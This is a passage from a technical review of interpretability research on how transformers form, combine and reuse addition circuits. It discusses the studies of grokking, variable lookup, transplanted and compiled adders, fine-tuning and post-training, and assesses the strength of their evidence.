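Before the second phase, blocking attention to an earlier step in the written solution already raised the loss more when the next step depended on it than when the two were unrelated. The model was therefore passing information along roughly the right route, but it often got the small sums within the steps wrong, and these errors spread to the final answer.

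During the second phase, the model made fewer errors in the small sums. Probes could read the right digit more accurately just before the model wrote it, especially in the last layers, and applying the model's output weights to those layers favoured that digit more strongly. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which a person recalls the result of a small sum instead of working it out.

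This order resembles the one Gopalani and Hu found in a related task, in which most of the delay came from learning where to attend. But the training text here includes every step, which makes the procedure much easier to learn than it would be from web pages. The model may also not use an addition circuit, in the strict sense, for the small sums. There are only 100 ordered pairs of single digits, so it could store the answers in a lookup table, and the probes cannot distinguish recall from calculation.

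### Pretraining on code or web text

Earlier training also affects how fast a model learns arithmetic. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic in either. Both models then had a matched 800 steps of arithmetic training. The training problems included single operations and multiplication followed by addition. The test problems reversed that order, as in (7 + 45) × 3 = 156.

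After the arithmetic phase, the model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, compared with 26 for the model pretrained on web text. Neither model had seen arithmetic before that phase, so the difference cannot come from sums learned earlier.

Code's advantage could come from notation, because the test problems list numbered steps with labels and separators, which look more like code than prose. Code may also teach a model to update a value from one line to the next, which these problems require. The arithmetic data included some problems written as lines of code, but removing them did no more harm than removing random data, so the advantage does not seem to depend on practising arithmetic in code form.

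Lee and colleagues did not look for circuits in these two models, so the model that learned faster may have formed its adder sooner, or it may have become better at passing results between steps. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because most of the study's configurations used a single random seed.

Whatever circuits the models formed during arithmetic training did not extend to larger numbers. The problems for the 86-million-parameter models added or subtracted numbers no larger than 99. When those numbers were replaced with three-digit ones, none of the study's models got more than 0.5% right.

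Lee and colleagues also trained a larger model on web text and arithmetic together, removing one kind of arithmetic data at a time. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when they removed the worked examples, but it solved 148 when they instead removed a random selection of the same size. Removing isolated facts such as 412+6=418 reduced the score to 126. The worked examples have the same format as the test, so their importance reflects that format as well as their arithmetic.

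### How this differs from grokking

The change in Pythia is gradual, unlike the delayed jump in modular addition. Varied training data probably explain much of the difference, as Fu and colleagues argued for number representations. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same set of about 3,830 sums, 40,000 times each. A language model is trained on new sums throughout pretraining, so it never has the long period of perfect training accuracy in which grokking takes place.

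Lee and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly. They kept the amount of text constant and reduced the number of distinct problems, so each problem appeared more often.

| Distinct problems | Average repetitions | Loss on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | About 7 | 2.47 |
| 200 | About 48 | 2.66 |
| 50 | About 173 | 2.76 |

More repetition and less variety made the model worse on new problems. Grokking networks eventually generalise despite thousands of repetitions, but only if the training set contains a large enough share of the possible sums. Fifty problems is a tiny share of the roughly 22 million possible ones.

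Regularisation was also much weaker. Nanda and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, while the main 152-million-parameter model of Lee and colleagues used 0.01. At its learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about 13% over the run. That is too little to remove a large memorised solution, but such a solution was also less likely to form because each problem appeared only about four times. Because the two set-ups differ in both data and weight decay, comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

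Accuracy can still rise quickly without grokking. The same 152-million-parameter model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 test problems at four points in training. Around those points, its loss on a sample of test problems was 0.342, 0.101, 0.0067 and 0.00055. The loss had fallen by about 70% before the model could solve a tenth of the problems. Grokking networks similarly make progress that their accuracy does not show.

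A gradual average can hide sudden changes. The Pythia study averaged over thousands of neurons at checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, so each neuron could have acquired its rule quickly and at a different time. Similarly, in the networks that learn to carry, the loss on each digit drops suddenly but the total loss falls in small steps.

OLMo-2-1B's score on addition rose from 2% to 37% when its training switched to curated data. The switch probably caused the rise. Li and Subramani think the curated data put more emphasis on the kinds of tasks they were testing.

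## How an addition circuit was joined to a variable-lookup circuit

To answer b+19 when b is 17, a network has to look up b and pass 17 to its addition circuit in a form the circuit can use. Exoo and colleagues observed this connection form in a two-layer transformer they examined throughout its training. The checkpoint studies of Pythia and OLMo could not show when it forms, because they tested addition with the numbers written out.

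### The task

Every sequence has 16 positions. The first 12 are for assignments, in which each variable comes directly before its number, and padding fills any unused places. A plus sign, the two operands and an equals sign follow. Without the padding, "c=1, b=17, b+19" becomes

c 1 b 17 + b 19 =

and the right answer is 36. There are 12 variables, all sums are modulo 59, and either operand can be a variable or a number. The value of b changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store it in its weights and has to read it from the sequence each time.

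Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, and also kept some variables out of one side of the sum. For example, the training data contained sums such as b+19, but none with b as the second operand. A network that learned each combination of variable and position as a separate case would fail on 19+b, while one with a general lookup circuit should get it right.

### One sum in the finished network

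In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it. Number tokens and the 12 assignment positions give variables high scores. These scores alone would let 17 attend to both c and b, but scores also tend to increase towards the right, so the nearest variable scores highest. The layer then adds a transformed copy of b's embedding to the vector at 17. This copy acts as a tag, because the vector now contains both a number and the name of the variable it belongs to. The vector at 1 gets a tag for c in the same way.

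Also in layer 1, "=" attends to the two operand positions, so its vector gets a tag for b. Layer 2 compares this tag with the tags at the assigned numbers. Two tags produce a high score only if they come from the same variable, so "=" attends to 17 and mostly ignores 1. It also attends to 19, which needs no lookup because the question gives it as a number. Layer 2 copies both numbers to "=", and its MLP adds them.

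This lookup circuit is a modified induction head. An ordinary induction head searches for the current token, but here the current token is always "=", so the network must first collect the names of the variables it needs. In c+b, "=" collects both names and attends to both assigned numbers. The network doesn't need to track which number came first, because order doesn't affect a sum.

### Whether one adder handles both kinds of sum

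Exoo and colleagues tested whether the network had learned separate ways to add written numbers and retrieved ones by examining what enters the layer 2 MLP. They took the embeddings of the two numbers in a sum, passed each through the matrix that layer 2 uses to copy information, and added the results. The vector that entered the MLP pointed in nearly the same direction as this total. When they shuffled the numbers so that the total came from a different sum, the two vectors were much less alike.

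They then ran this part of the network alone. They gave the MLP the total for each pair of numbers, with no assignments and no attention, and read the answer from the output weights. This isolated circuit was 99.94% accurate, getting only two pairs wrong. A sum with a variable therefore gives the MLP almost the same input as a plain sum, and that input is enough to produce the right answer. The MLP also adds much like Gromov's hand-built adder. The inputs to one of its neurons almost exactly match a wave of frequency 11 in that adder.

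These results are strong evidence for a shared adder, although the two inputs can have similar directions without being identical. The vector at "=" also contains tags and position information, which could have a small effect on the answer.

### The order in which the parts appeared

Exoo and colleagues tracked the parts of this circuit with seven progress measures. One was the accuracy of the isolated adder, which let them tell whether the network could add before it could find the right numbers. Others recorded which positions attended to which, how well the tags matched, and whether a probe at an assigned number could identify its variable.

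| Training steps | Change inside the network | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | The MLP learns to add, and tags begin to appear at assigned numbers | Plain sums reach 100% |
| 5,300 to 5,400 | "=" starts attending to variables among the operands, and tags start to match reliably | Sums with variables improve sharply, except those with withheld positions |
| 14,500 to 16,000 | "=" attends more strongly to b | Sums with withheld positions catch up |

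Before step 5,300, matching tags scored only slightly higher than non-matching ones in layer 2. Within about 100 steps, they scored clearly higher, and "=" was attending to both operands. This change connected the lookup circuit to an adder that already worked.

The two changes may have happened together because each is of little use without the other. Collecting the tag for b at "=" helps only if layer 2 can match it to the tag at 17, and layer 2 has nothing to match until "=" has collected the tag. Once both work a little, improving either makes the other more useful.

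After the jump, the probe could identify the variable at every assigned number, but the measures of routing stayed between 80% and 99%. Much of the remaining problem came from b, because "=" attended less to b than to other variables in layer 1. When b was the second operand, its tag was therefore too weak for layer 2 to find the number assigned to b, and the network failed completely on two-variable sums with b second.

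The network later got these sums right even though its training data never included them. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the attention score for b rose, and both the matching in layer 2 and the accuracy improved with it. The score probably rose because each layer 1 score is the sum of a contribution from the token and one from its position. Training on b as the first operand can strengthen the token's contribution, which also counts when b comes second. The lookup circuit was therefore still growing at this late stage.

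The weight analysis covers one training run, but Exoo and colleagues also report the accuracy of a second run that started from different random weights. The second run had the same two jumps in the same order, but at different steps, and the weakly connected variable that lagged behind was k as the first operand instead.

The training data had to include about 25% of the number pairs, which the adder probably requires, and sums with two variables at a ratio of about 0.2. The second threshold suggests that the network needs some direct training on looking up two variables at once, even if it can already look up one.

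### How an existing adder helps the network learn the lookup

Exoo and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the link could form in a simplified network where only the layer 2 attention scores can change. The MLP can already add, layer 1 has already attached the tags, and "=" already holds the tag of the variable in the question. At the start, "=" attends mainly to the operand written as a number. One sufficiently large training step on sums with one variable then makes matching tags score higher than non-matching ones.

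The simplified adder squares its inputs, as Gromov's does. If "=" gives a share ρ₁ of its attention to 19 and a share ρ₂ to 17, the right answer, 36, gets a score of 2ρ₁ρ₂. The adder also gives a score of ρ₁² to 38 (19+19) and ρ₂² to 34 (17+17). The shares of attention in the table are invented.

| Attention to 19 and 17 | Score of 36 | Score of 38 | Score of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 3% | 0.036 | 0.360 | 0.001 |
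| 60% and 13% | 0.156 | 0.360 | 0.017 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the first row, the network would answer 38, as if it had added 19 to itself. But more attention to 17 raises the score of the correct answer, 36, because the adder adds 17 to the 19 it already has. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting attention to the assigned number, even while the network's answer is still wrong. If the MLP could not yet add, more attention to 17 would have no consistent effect on the correct answer's score, so training would not reinforce it.

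This explains why training favours attention to 17 in one sum, but the network must learn a rule that works in every sum. The vector at 17 contains the number, its position and the tag for b. Over many training sums, the number assigned to b and its position vary, so their effects on the attention scores mostly average out. But the tag always matches the tag at "=", so the changes that strengthen this match add up.

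The terms for 38 and 34 average out exactly. The answer 38 is right only when b is also 19, which happens in one sum in 59. A network that has not yet learned to use variables gives each answer a probability of about one in 59, so on average training neither raises nor lowers the score of 38.

If t_v is the tag of variable v, p is the vector for the position of "=" and W is the matrix of layer 2 attention scores, one step changes W by approximately

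Σ t_v(t_v + p)ᵀ, summed over the variables v.

Each term adds 1 to the score of a number with tag t_v, regardless of the question, and another 1 if "=" holds the same tag. In the example, the score of 17 rises by 2, and the score of 1, the number assigned to c, rises by 1. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so if the two numbers started with equal scores, "=" now attends to 17 about 2.7 times as much as to 1. Exoo and colleagues expect further training on sequences with several assignments to reduce the unwanted attention to 1.

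The theorem makes two assumptions that fit the real network poorly. It requires far more numbers and positions than variables, but the network has 59 numbers, 16 positions and 12 variables. Leaving aside an unknown constant, the error in the formula then includes

12 × (1/59 + 1/16) ≈ 0.95,

which is nearly as large as the 1 that a matching tag contributes. The formula may still describe the right change, but the proof does not guarantee it for a network of this size.

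The other assumption is that "=" already holds the variable's tag. In the trained network, "=" began collecting these tags only between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the matching in layer 2 improved. The theorem therefore explains the improvement in matching only if the tags are already in place, and it doesn't explain how they got there. It also assumes that the adder already exists, so it doesn't explain why addition came first or predict when the link would form.

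### Learning to look up variables without adding

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a harder form of lookup, without addition. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. Each program has 16 lines of assignments and a final line naming the variable whose value the network must give. An assignment sets a variable to either a number or another variable. If a program contains b=8, q=b and z=q among unrelated lines and the final line names z, the network has to follow a chain of three assignments to answer 8. Chains can have up to four assignments.

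The network went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Gave a digit, but not reliably the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Often gave the number from line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Up to more than 99.9% | Followed the chain of assignments |

The shortcuts in the second phase worked because of how the researchers generated the programs. Longer chains were more likely to be extended, so the number at the start of a chain was often in one of the first lines. Five more runs with different random starts also went through three phases, with transitions at similar points.

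To find out when each mechanism formed, Wu and colleagues used activation patching at successive checkpoints. They changed the number at the start of a chain, such as the 8 in b=8, and noted which patches made the network answer with the new number. In the shortcut for line 1, the first layers moved the number directly to the final position. In the general mechanism, layers 6 to 9 moved it along the chain. This route was working well by step 60,000 for programs with one assignment in the chain, and developed later for chains of two.

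One attention head in the finished network helps with both the second and the third assignment in a chain, so these steps share at least part of their mechanism. This sharing may be why the network can follow chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer isn't in the first two lines.

The model kept its shortcut for line 1 even after it learned the general mechanism. From the second phase until the end of training, patching the shortcut changed the output in over 80% of cases where the answer was on that line. Because of the shortcut, accuracy on programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines dropped sharply if the answer was on line 1, but stayed high if it was further down.

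Wu and colleagues conclude that the final solution builds on the earlier heuristics, in contrast to accounts of grokking in which a network discards them. The evidence supports this well for the line 1 heuristic, but the network gave up the line 2 heuristic, which mattered only early in training.

The finished network stores a number and its variable's name in separate directions of the same vector, much like the tagged numbers of Exoo and colleagues. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had the expected effect in 87%. The two networks therefore learned similar ways to link names to values, despite their different sizes and tasks.

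A probe could recover the values of all the variables from a single vector in less than 9% of cases. The values may be spread over many positions, with the final position retrieving only the one needed to answer the question. Wu and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the network tracks only the relevant assignments. This seems less likely because the question comes last and earlier positions cannot attend to it, so processing there can't depend on which variable the question asks about.

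Lookup took much longer to learn here than in the smaller network, but this doesn't show that an adder speeds up learning, because the programs here are longer, the chains have several steps and the data rewarded a shortcut. A fairer test would be to train Exoo and colleagues' network on questions such as "c=1, c=?" with and without plain sums, and compare when the lookup circuit forms.

### Combining several arithmetic skills

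A network may also need to combine skills without being told which calculation to do. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on rules of the form

z = ax + by, modulo 29.

Each sequence gives up to 32 examples of x, y and z for one rule but never states a or b. There are 841 possible rules, and the researchers withheld some of them from training, along with some pairs of x and y. At the end of training, a network was in one of four phases, depending on whether it could handle the withheld rules, the withheld pairs, both or neither.

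| Phase | Trained rules, new pairs | New rules, trained pairs | New rules, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | No | No | No |
| In-distribution generalisation | Yes | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | No | Yes | No |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of training rules and the share of pairs in the training data determine which of these phases a network ends up in, as in a phase diagram. A network doesn't pass through the phases in order. Six-layer networks could solve new rules only when trained on at least 256 rules, and they became less accurate on the trained rules as this ability appeared.

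The networks used two methods for new rules. Suppose a and b are both 6. The example x=2, y=3 gives z=1, because 6×2 + 6×3 is 30, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 29. If the next question is x=4, y=6, both inputs have doubled, so the answer doubles to 2. This method, called ratio matching, needs only multiplication, but it works only when the new pair is a multiple of an earlier one. The second method, which He, Doshi and colleagues call modular regression, combines examples. If another example is x=1, y=5, with z=7, the network can add it to the first to answer x=3, y=8, which gives 8.

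The researchers found that two-layer networks relied on ratio matching no matter how many examples they saw. Four-layer networks started with ratio matching but switched to modular regression within a sequence once they had seen enough examples. The researchers therefore describe the four-layer networks as combining three skills: representing the numbers suitably, multiplying and adding.

The evidence for the addition skill is much weaker than it is for Exoo and colleagues' network. The four-layer networks gave correct answers that ratio matching could not produce, and their last layer represented inputs similarly when they had the same value of ax+by. But the researchers found no clear sign in the MLP layers of the wave-based addition known from simpler networks. They showed that the networks combine examples as if they were adding, but did not identify an addition circuit or when it became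 connected to the other skills.

Their training curves show that such an ability can later disappear. In a six-layer network trained on 256 rules, accuracy on new rules rose and then fell as training continued, perhaps because memorising circuits eventually dominated. This effect disappeared with more rules. The researchers could get the networks to train only when they included every rule equally often in each batch and gave all the rules the same sequence of inputs.

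### Solving a combined task without joining circuits

A network can also solve a task with two steps without carrying out the steps separately. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested this with one power inside another,

b^(a^x), modulo 59.

For example, if a=2 and x=3, the inner power is 8 and the answer is b⁸. As in the previous task, the network has to infer a and b from examples. One group of eight-layer transformers trained on sequences that gave examples of each single power, then examples of the combined task. The other group also trained on single powers, but never in the same sequence as the combined task.

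Both groups of networks became quite accurate on unseen combinations of a and b, but during the combined task, probes could read the inner power much better in the networks that had seen the single powers first. These networks also made far fewer errors on the first combined example. The networks trained the other way could often find the right answer from enough examples, apparently without computing the inner power as a separate value.

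The researchers then showed the networks single powers with one pair of values for a and b, followed by combined examples with a different pair. Networks trained on sequences with ten examples of each single power and four of the combined task failed, and further combined examples did not help them. This is better evidence than the probes, because it shows that the networks' answers depended on the single powers. Networks trained with four examples of each single power and 16 of the combined task did improve slightly. They seem to have used both methods, computing the inner power for the first combined example and then relying more on the combined examples.

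## What further training does to an existing addition circuit

Exoo and colleagues trained their network on both plain sums and sums with variables from the first step. Language models usually train in stages, so a model may already be able to add when its training data changes. The new training could keep the adder, with the same components adding in the same way. It could rewire the adder, so that the same components exchange different information or take on extra work. Or it could replace the adder, so that other components do the adding and ablating the old ones no longer affects sums.

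To tell these outcomes apart, researchers must know how the network adds before the new training and then intervene on the same components afterwards. This is easiest in small networks, where they can install a known adder.

### Transplanting an adder

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, an earlier version of their study of 46 models, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied the weights of a trained six-digit adder into a larger transformer. The adder had two layers with three attention heads each, and the larger network typically had three layers with four heads each. The researchers put the adder in the first two layers, where they thought the network was most likely to reuse it, and gave the other components random weights. They then trained the whole network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Nine of the 12 models trained this way got fewer than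 ten additions and fewer than ten subtractions wrong in a million.

They ablated one node at a time to find out what had happened to the adder, where a node is an attention head or an MLP layer at one token position. They separated subtractions with positive answers from those with negative answers because the two need different calculations. The counts for one of the models are as follows.

| Type of question | Nodes used | From the adder | Other nodes |
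|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| Any of these | 96 | 48 | 48 |

The model kept most of the adder, since 42 of the 48 inserted nodes still mattered for addition. But 19 other nodes were also used for addition, so the model no longer added in exactly the same way. In a map of one six-digit model, 39 of the 48 inserted nodes had come to be used for two or all three types of question.

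After further training, nodes that had added the two digits in a column also subtracted them, and some nodes that had detected carries also detected borrows. When the units digits are 3 and 7, for example, the units digit of the answer is 0 in 53+27=80, 6 in 53−27=26 and 4 in 23−47=−24. A head that attends only to the 3 and the 7 cannot determine which of these is correct. Quirke and colleagues think that it outputs all three and that an MLP layer selects one. They found other heads that attend to the operator and to the sign of the answer, which would provide the information needed for this choice, but they did not show how the MLP layer makes it.

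The models also learned to predict the sign of the answer, which addition does not require. At the first token, they used the leading digit of the first number as a clue, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one. The resulting prediction is sometimes wrong, so other components have to correct it.

The current version of the paper still uses the transplant. Of its 23 models that both add and subtract, 14 started from a trained adder and nine from random weights. The paper reports that nodes also served both operations in models without a transplant, so sharing does not require starting from a trained adder.

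The transplant did not clearly make the models more accurate either. Two six-digit models had the same size, random seed and number of training steps. The one with a transplant made no errors in a million questions of either kind, and the one without made one. The transplanted model used more heads, 72 compared with 54, counting each head once for every position where it mattered. With 11-digit numbers, a transplanted model got 11,066 additions wrong in a million, while a similar model that started from random weights got none wrong. These are single runs, but the second pair shows that a model can start with an adder and still make many addition errors after training.

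Quirke and colleagues also tried to protect the adder by copying its original weights back into the model every 100 training steps, but concluded that this restricts learning too much. Their error counts suggest that the restriction mattered mainly in the MLP layers. A model with only its attention heads restored got 3 additions and 8 subtractions wrong in a million, while one with its MLP layers restored too got 17 additions and 3,120 subtractions wrong. This fits the proposal that the MLP layers have to learn to select among several possible digits. But each result comes from one model, and the second model also had fewer heads per layer.

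The training data included addition throughout, which probably helped preserve the adder. Training on only subtraction in the second stage would test whether the adder survives without addition examples. The researchers compared only the start and end of training, so the order in which the nodes became involved in subtraction is unknown.

### Fine-tuning a weak adder

Nobody has such a complete description of the adder in a pretrained language model, so researchers compare extracted circuits instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, did this during fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a narrower set of data. Their main model was Pythia-1.4B. They fine-tuned it separately on five kinds of problem:

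- addition and subtraction, with versions for numbers up to 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500
- multiplication and division
- continuing arithmetic and geometric sequences
- finding least common multiples
- evaluating linear functions

Before fine-tuning, the model got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, and 9.9% with numbers up to 500. Training all its weights on arithmetic raised these figures to 96.8% and 63.6%. The experiment therefore examines how a model that adds poorly improves with arithmetic training, not whether a model that adds well keeps that ability when trained on something else.

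Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. At each of ten checkpoints and before the start, the researchers extracted a circuit using pairs of prompts such as 12+7 and 12−7. They scored each edge by

|(e′ − e) · g|

where e is the activity the edge carries for the first prompt, e′ is its activity for the second, and g is the average gradient of the loss at five points between the two. The score estimates how much the output would change if that edge alone carried the activity from the other prompt. The circuit consisted of the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

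The circuits for most tasks were more than 80% faithful at every stage, and the circuit for addition and subtraction was 77.5% faithful before fine-tuning. A circuit that reproduces a poor model's mistakes also gets a high faithfulness score, so this does not mean that the model could already add well.

As accuracy rose, fewer nodes and edges entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints. Relative to the size of the first circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by changing the connections between components.

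The method somewhat favours this conclusion because it selects edges, and a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces ten of them, half of its original edges are gone but the number of nodes is unchanged. A ratio above one is therefore unsurprising, and the study does not estimate the ratio that random changes in the scores would produce.

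The choice of prompts also limits what the circuits can show. The model's activity at the position of 12 is identical in 12+7 and 12−7, because 12 comes before the operator. This makes e′ − e zero, so every edge within that position scores zero, even if the sum depends on it. The circuits for addition and subtraction must therefore emphasise how the model distinguishes the two operations, and could miss changes in how it represents the numbers.

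The location of the changes is probably more reliable, because it was similar for all five ranges of numbers. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while edges appeared and disappeared mostly in the middle layers. The early layers changed very little. In the other four tasks, the changes involved the later layers more. Training all the weights produced much the same pattern as LoRA. Larger models changed more than smaller ones.

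The researchers also tested whether the layers that changed most were the ones that mattered. They gave the five layers whose edges had changed most a larger share of LoRA's added weights and trained the model again from its pretrained state. With numbers up to 300, accuracy averaged 82.7% over five runs. It was 77.5% when they favoured five random layers, and 78.4% with ordinary LoRA, which had slightly more added weights in total. This is better evidence than a count of edges, because it tests a prediction based on the circuits. However, the selected layers also had a higher learning rate, which may explain part of the gain if the random layers did not have it too.

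### Compound problems

Wang, Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a compound task made up of two-step problems, such as (61−45)×45. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared the merged circuit with the one for the compound task. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring edges each pair of circuits shared.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
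|---|---|---|---|
| Merged circuit and compound task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

They take this as evidence that the merged circuit approximates the compound one. These two circuits do share more edges than the other pairs, but even circuits for different operations share about half of their top 100 edges. Comparing the compound circuit with each single-operation circuit separately would be more informative, because it would show how much the merging adds.

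The merged circuit is also least likely to contain the connection that makes the task compound, which passes the result of the subtraction to the multiplication. In (61−45)×45, that result is 16. Neither task needs this connection by itself, so it may be among the 31 top edges that the merged circuit lacks. The researchers did not examine those edges or patch the intermediate result. The study therefore shows reuse of edges, but not the kind of integration that Exoo and colleagues observed between a lookup circuit and an adder.

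Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on these problems, from 0.9% to 64.7% with the best version of ordinary LoRA. Accuracy reached 67.2% when the compound circuit was used to choose which layers to favour, 65.5% with the merged circuit, and 62.3% with random layers. The merged circuit was therefore a reasonable guide to where training would help, although the differences are small.

### Addition after a model's post-training

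Companies and institutes also train their language models further to turn them into assistants. This post-training covers many subjects, and its effect on addition is mostly incidental. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage:

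1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses.
2. Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which training reinforces responses whose answers a program can confirm.

The standard test set had 128 additions each for numbers of two, four and six digits, including some with a carry through every column. Each version answered once giving only the result and once showing written working (a chain of thought).

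Written working raised accuracy significantly only in the final version, by 6.2 percentage points. This comparison includes only problems for which both responses ended within 2,048 tokens. That left 383 problems for the first version and 291 for the final one, which often failed to stop writing on six-digit sums. The three figures therefore describe somewhat different sets of problems. The final version's gain was also not significantly different from the first version's.

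In a second experiment, Dalton gave each version of the model the working that another version had written and asked for the answer. All three versions did about equally well when given the same working, and all three did better with working from the final version. So the later training improved the working the model wrote but had little effect on how well it could get an answer from the same working.

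### Carries inside the model and on the page

Dalton also trained linear probes on the first and final versions to read the carry into each column, the carry out of it and the answer digit. The probes covered every layer, both at the end of the question and partway through the written working. The carry probes also covered the position of each answer digit. All the probes were about equally accurate in both versions, so reinforcement learning had apparently changed this information little.

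To test whether the model uses the carries that the probes found, Dalton tried to change one and observe the effect. Take 247+135=382, where the units column carries a 1 to the tens. Without that carry, the tens digit would be 7 instead of 8 and the other digits would stay the same, so a successful intervention would change the answer to 372. Three methods failed to do this reliably:

- Pushing the activity along the directions the probes had found did not change carries correctly.
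- A method that learns which part of the activity to swap between two problems produced the predicted answer for one of 64 pairs in the first version and eight of 64 in the final one.
- Replacing the activity at layer 27 for the eight tokens just before a column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

The model may spread the carry over many positions, represent it in a way these methods cannot change, or not use separate carries at all. The study did not identify an addition circuit, so it can't show whether post-training kept, rewired or replaced one.

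The written carries were easier to test. Dalton divided the model's written working into sentences, headings and bullet points, then blocked the model's attention to one of these at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first. But the second version's accuracy did not improve to match, so depending more on the written steps does not by itself produce better answers.

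In another test, the models wrote the rest of the solution themselves while the block stayed in place. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry did little more harm than blocking a random statement. When Dalton also blocked the statement just before it, which usually computed the carry, the final version changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he blocked random pairs of statements. The model can evidently recover a carry from nearby text if one mention is missing. But blocking both statements also affected other digits, so the damage was not specific to the carry.

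These results suggest that post-training taught the model to write down intermediate results that its existing abilities could use. They don't distinguish the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the data, because the training stages differed in both and all included mathematics. In subtraction, the later versions again depended more on the written steps, but the difference was smaller for borrows than for carries.

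### Adding a circuit without training

An adder can be built into a pretrained model without any training examples. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculated the weights of an exact arithmetic circuit from formulas and inserted them into two language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies.

Sah made room for the circuit by lengthening the vectors in the residual stream. Granite's vectors grew from 2,560 entries to 3,700, with the new entries reserved for arithmetic. The original weights do not read the new entries, so the circuit can store digits and carries there without disturbing the rest of the model. The circuit has at most 1.33 million non-zero weights in Granite, less than 0.04% of the total.

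The main difficulty is that the model rescales each vector before every layer by a factor that depends on all its entries. This factor can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might reach the next layer as 1.4 or 70. The circuit therefore stores a reference value of 1 next to each number. If the factor is 0.2, the layer receives 1.4 and 0.2, whose ratio is still 7. A group of neurons with exponentially spaced input weights approximates this division. Multiplying both values by the same factor shifts the activity along the group, so the neurons' total output hardly changes.

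On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite got 99.17% right and Qwen 100%. Granite's errors disappeared when the circuit ran at higher numerical precision. After writing an answer in the middle of a sentence, the models continued the sentence correctly in 98% to 100% of cases. For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models with LoRA on 12,800 arithmetic problems, reaching accuracies of 42.2% and 61.7%. That run lasted only 400 steps, so the comparison shows how much easier specifying an exact circuit is than learning one quickly, but not how accurate the models could become with longer fine-tuning. All these figures come from a single-author preprint.

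The compiled circuit shows that a pretrained model can work with an exact adder, but the connection between them is narrow. The original weights cannot read the circuit's entries, so the model can use a sum only after the circuit has written it out as text. Sah also decided in advance which tokens activate the circuit and where it finds its operands. A trained network has to learn these connections, and the compiled circuit doesn't show how it does so.

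The separation also explains why the compiled adder can stay fixed, while a transplanted one does poorly if its weights are restored. The models of Quirke and colleagues had to learn subtraction partly with the transplanted adder's components, whereas nothing else in Granite depends on the compiled entries. Granite could be trained further on sums with variables, with the compiled adder in place and the original weights free to connect to it. This would show whether the model learns to send retrieved values to the existing adder or builds another.

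## How finished language models use addition inside other tasks

A trained language model can use a sum without writing it out, which the adder that Sah compiled into Granite cannot do. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February.

### How Llama finds the month

The researchers tested questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to twice the length of the cycle. The model did well except when the count went past the end of the cycle, such as past December.

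| Task | Questions | Accuracy without wrapping | Accuracy with wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

The model was less accurate when it had to count past December, which suggests that it does not find its answers by moving round a circle of months. On a circle, going past December should be no harder than going past June. The model does not seem to use a general method for modular addition either, because it did poorly when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24.

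To find where the model combines the month and the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a vector. The method learns a few directions that should contain one quantity, such as the starting month. If R is the matrix of those directions, h the vector in the original run and h′ the vector in another run, the patched vector is

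h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

This replaces the vector's components along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

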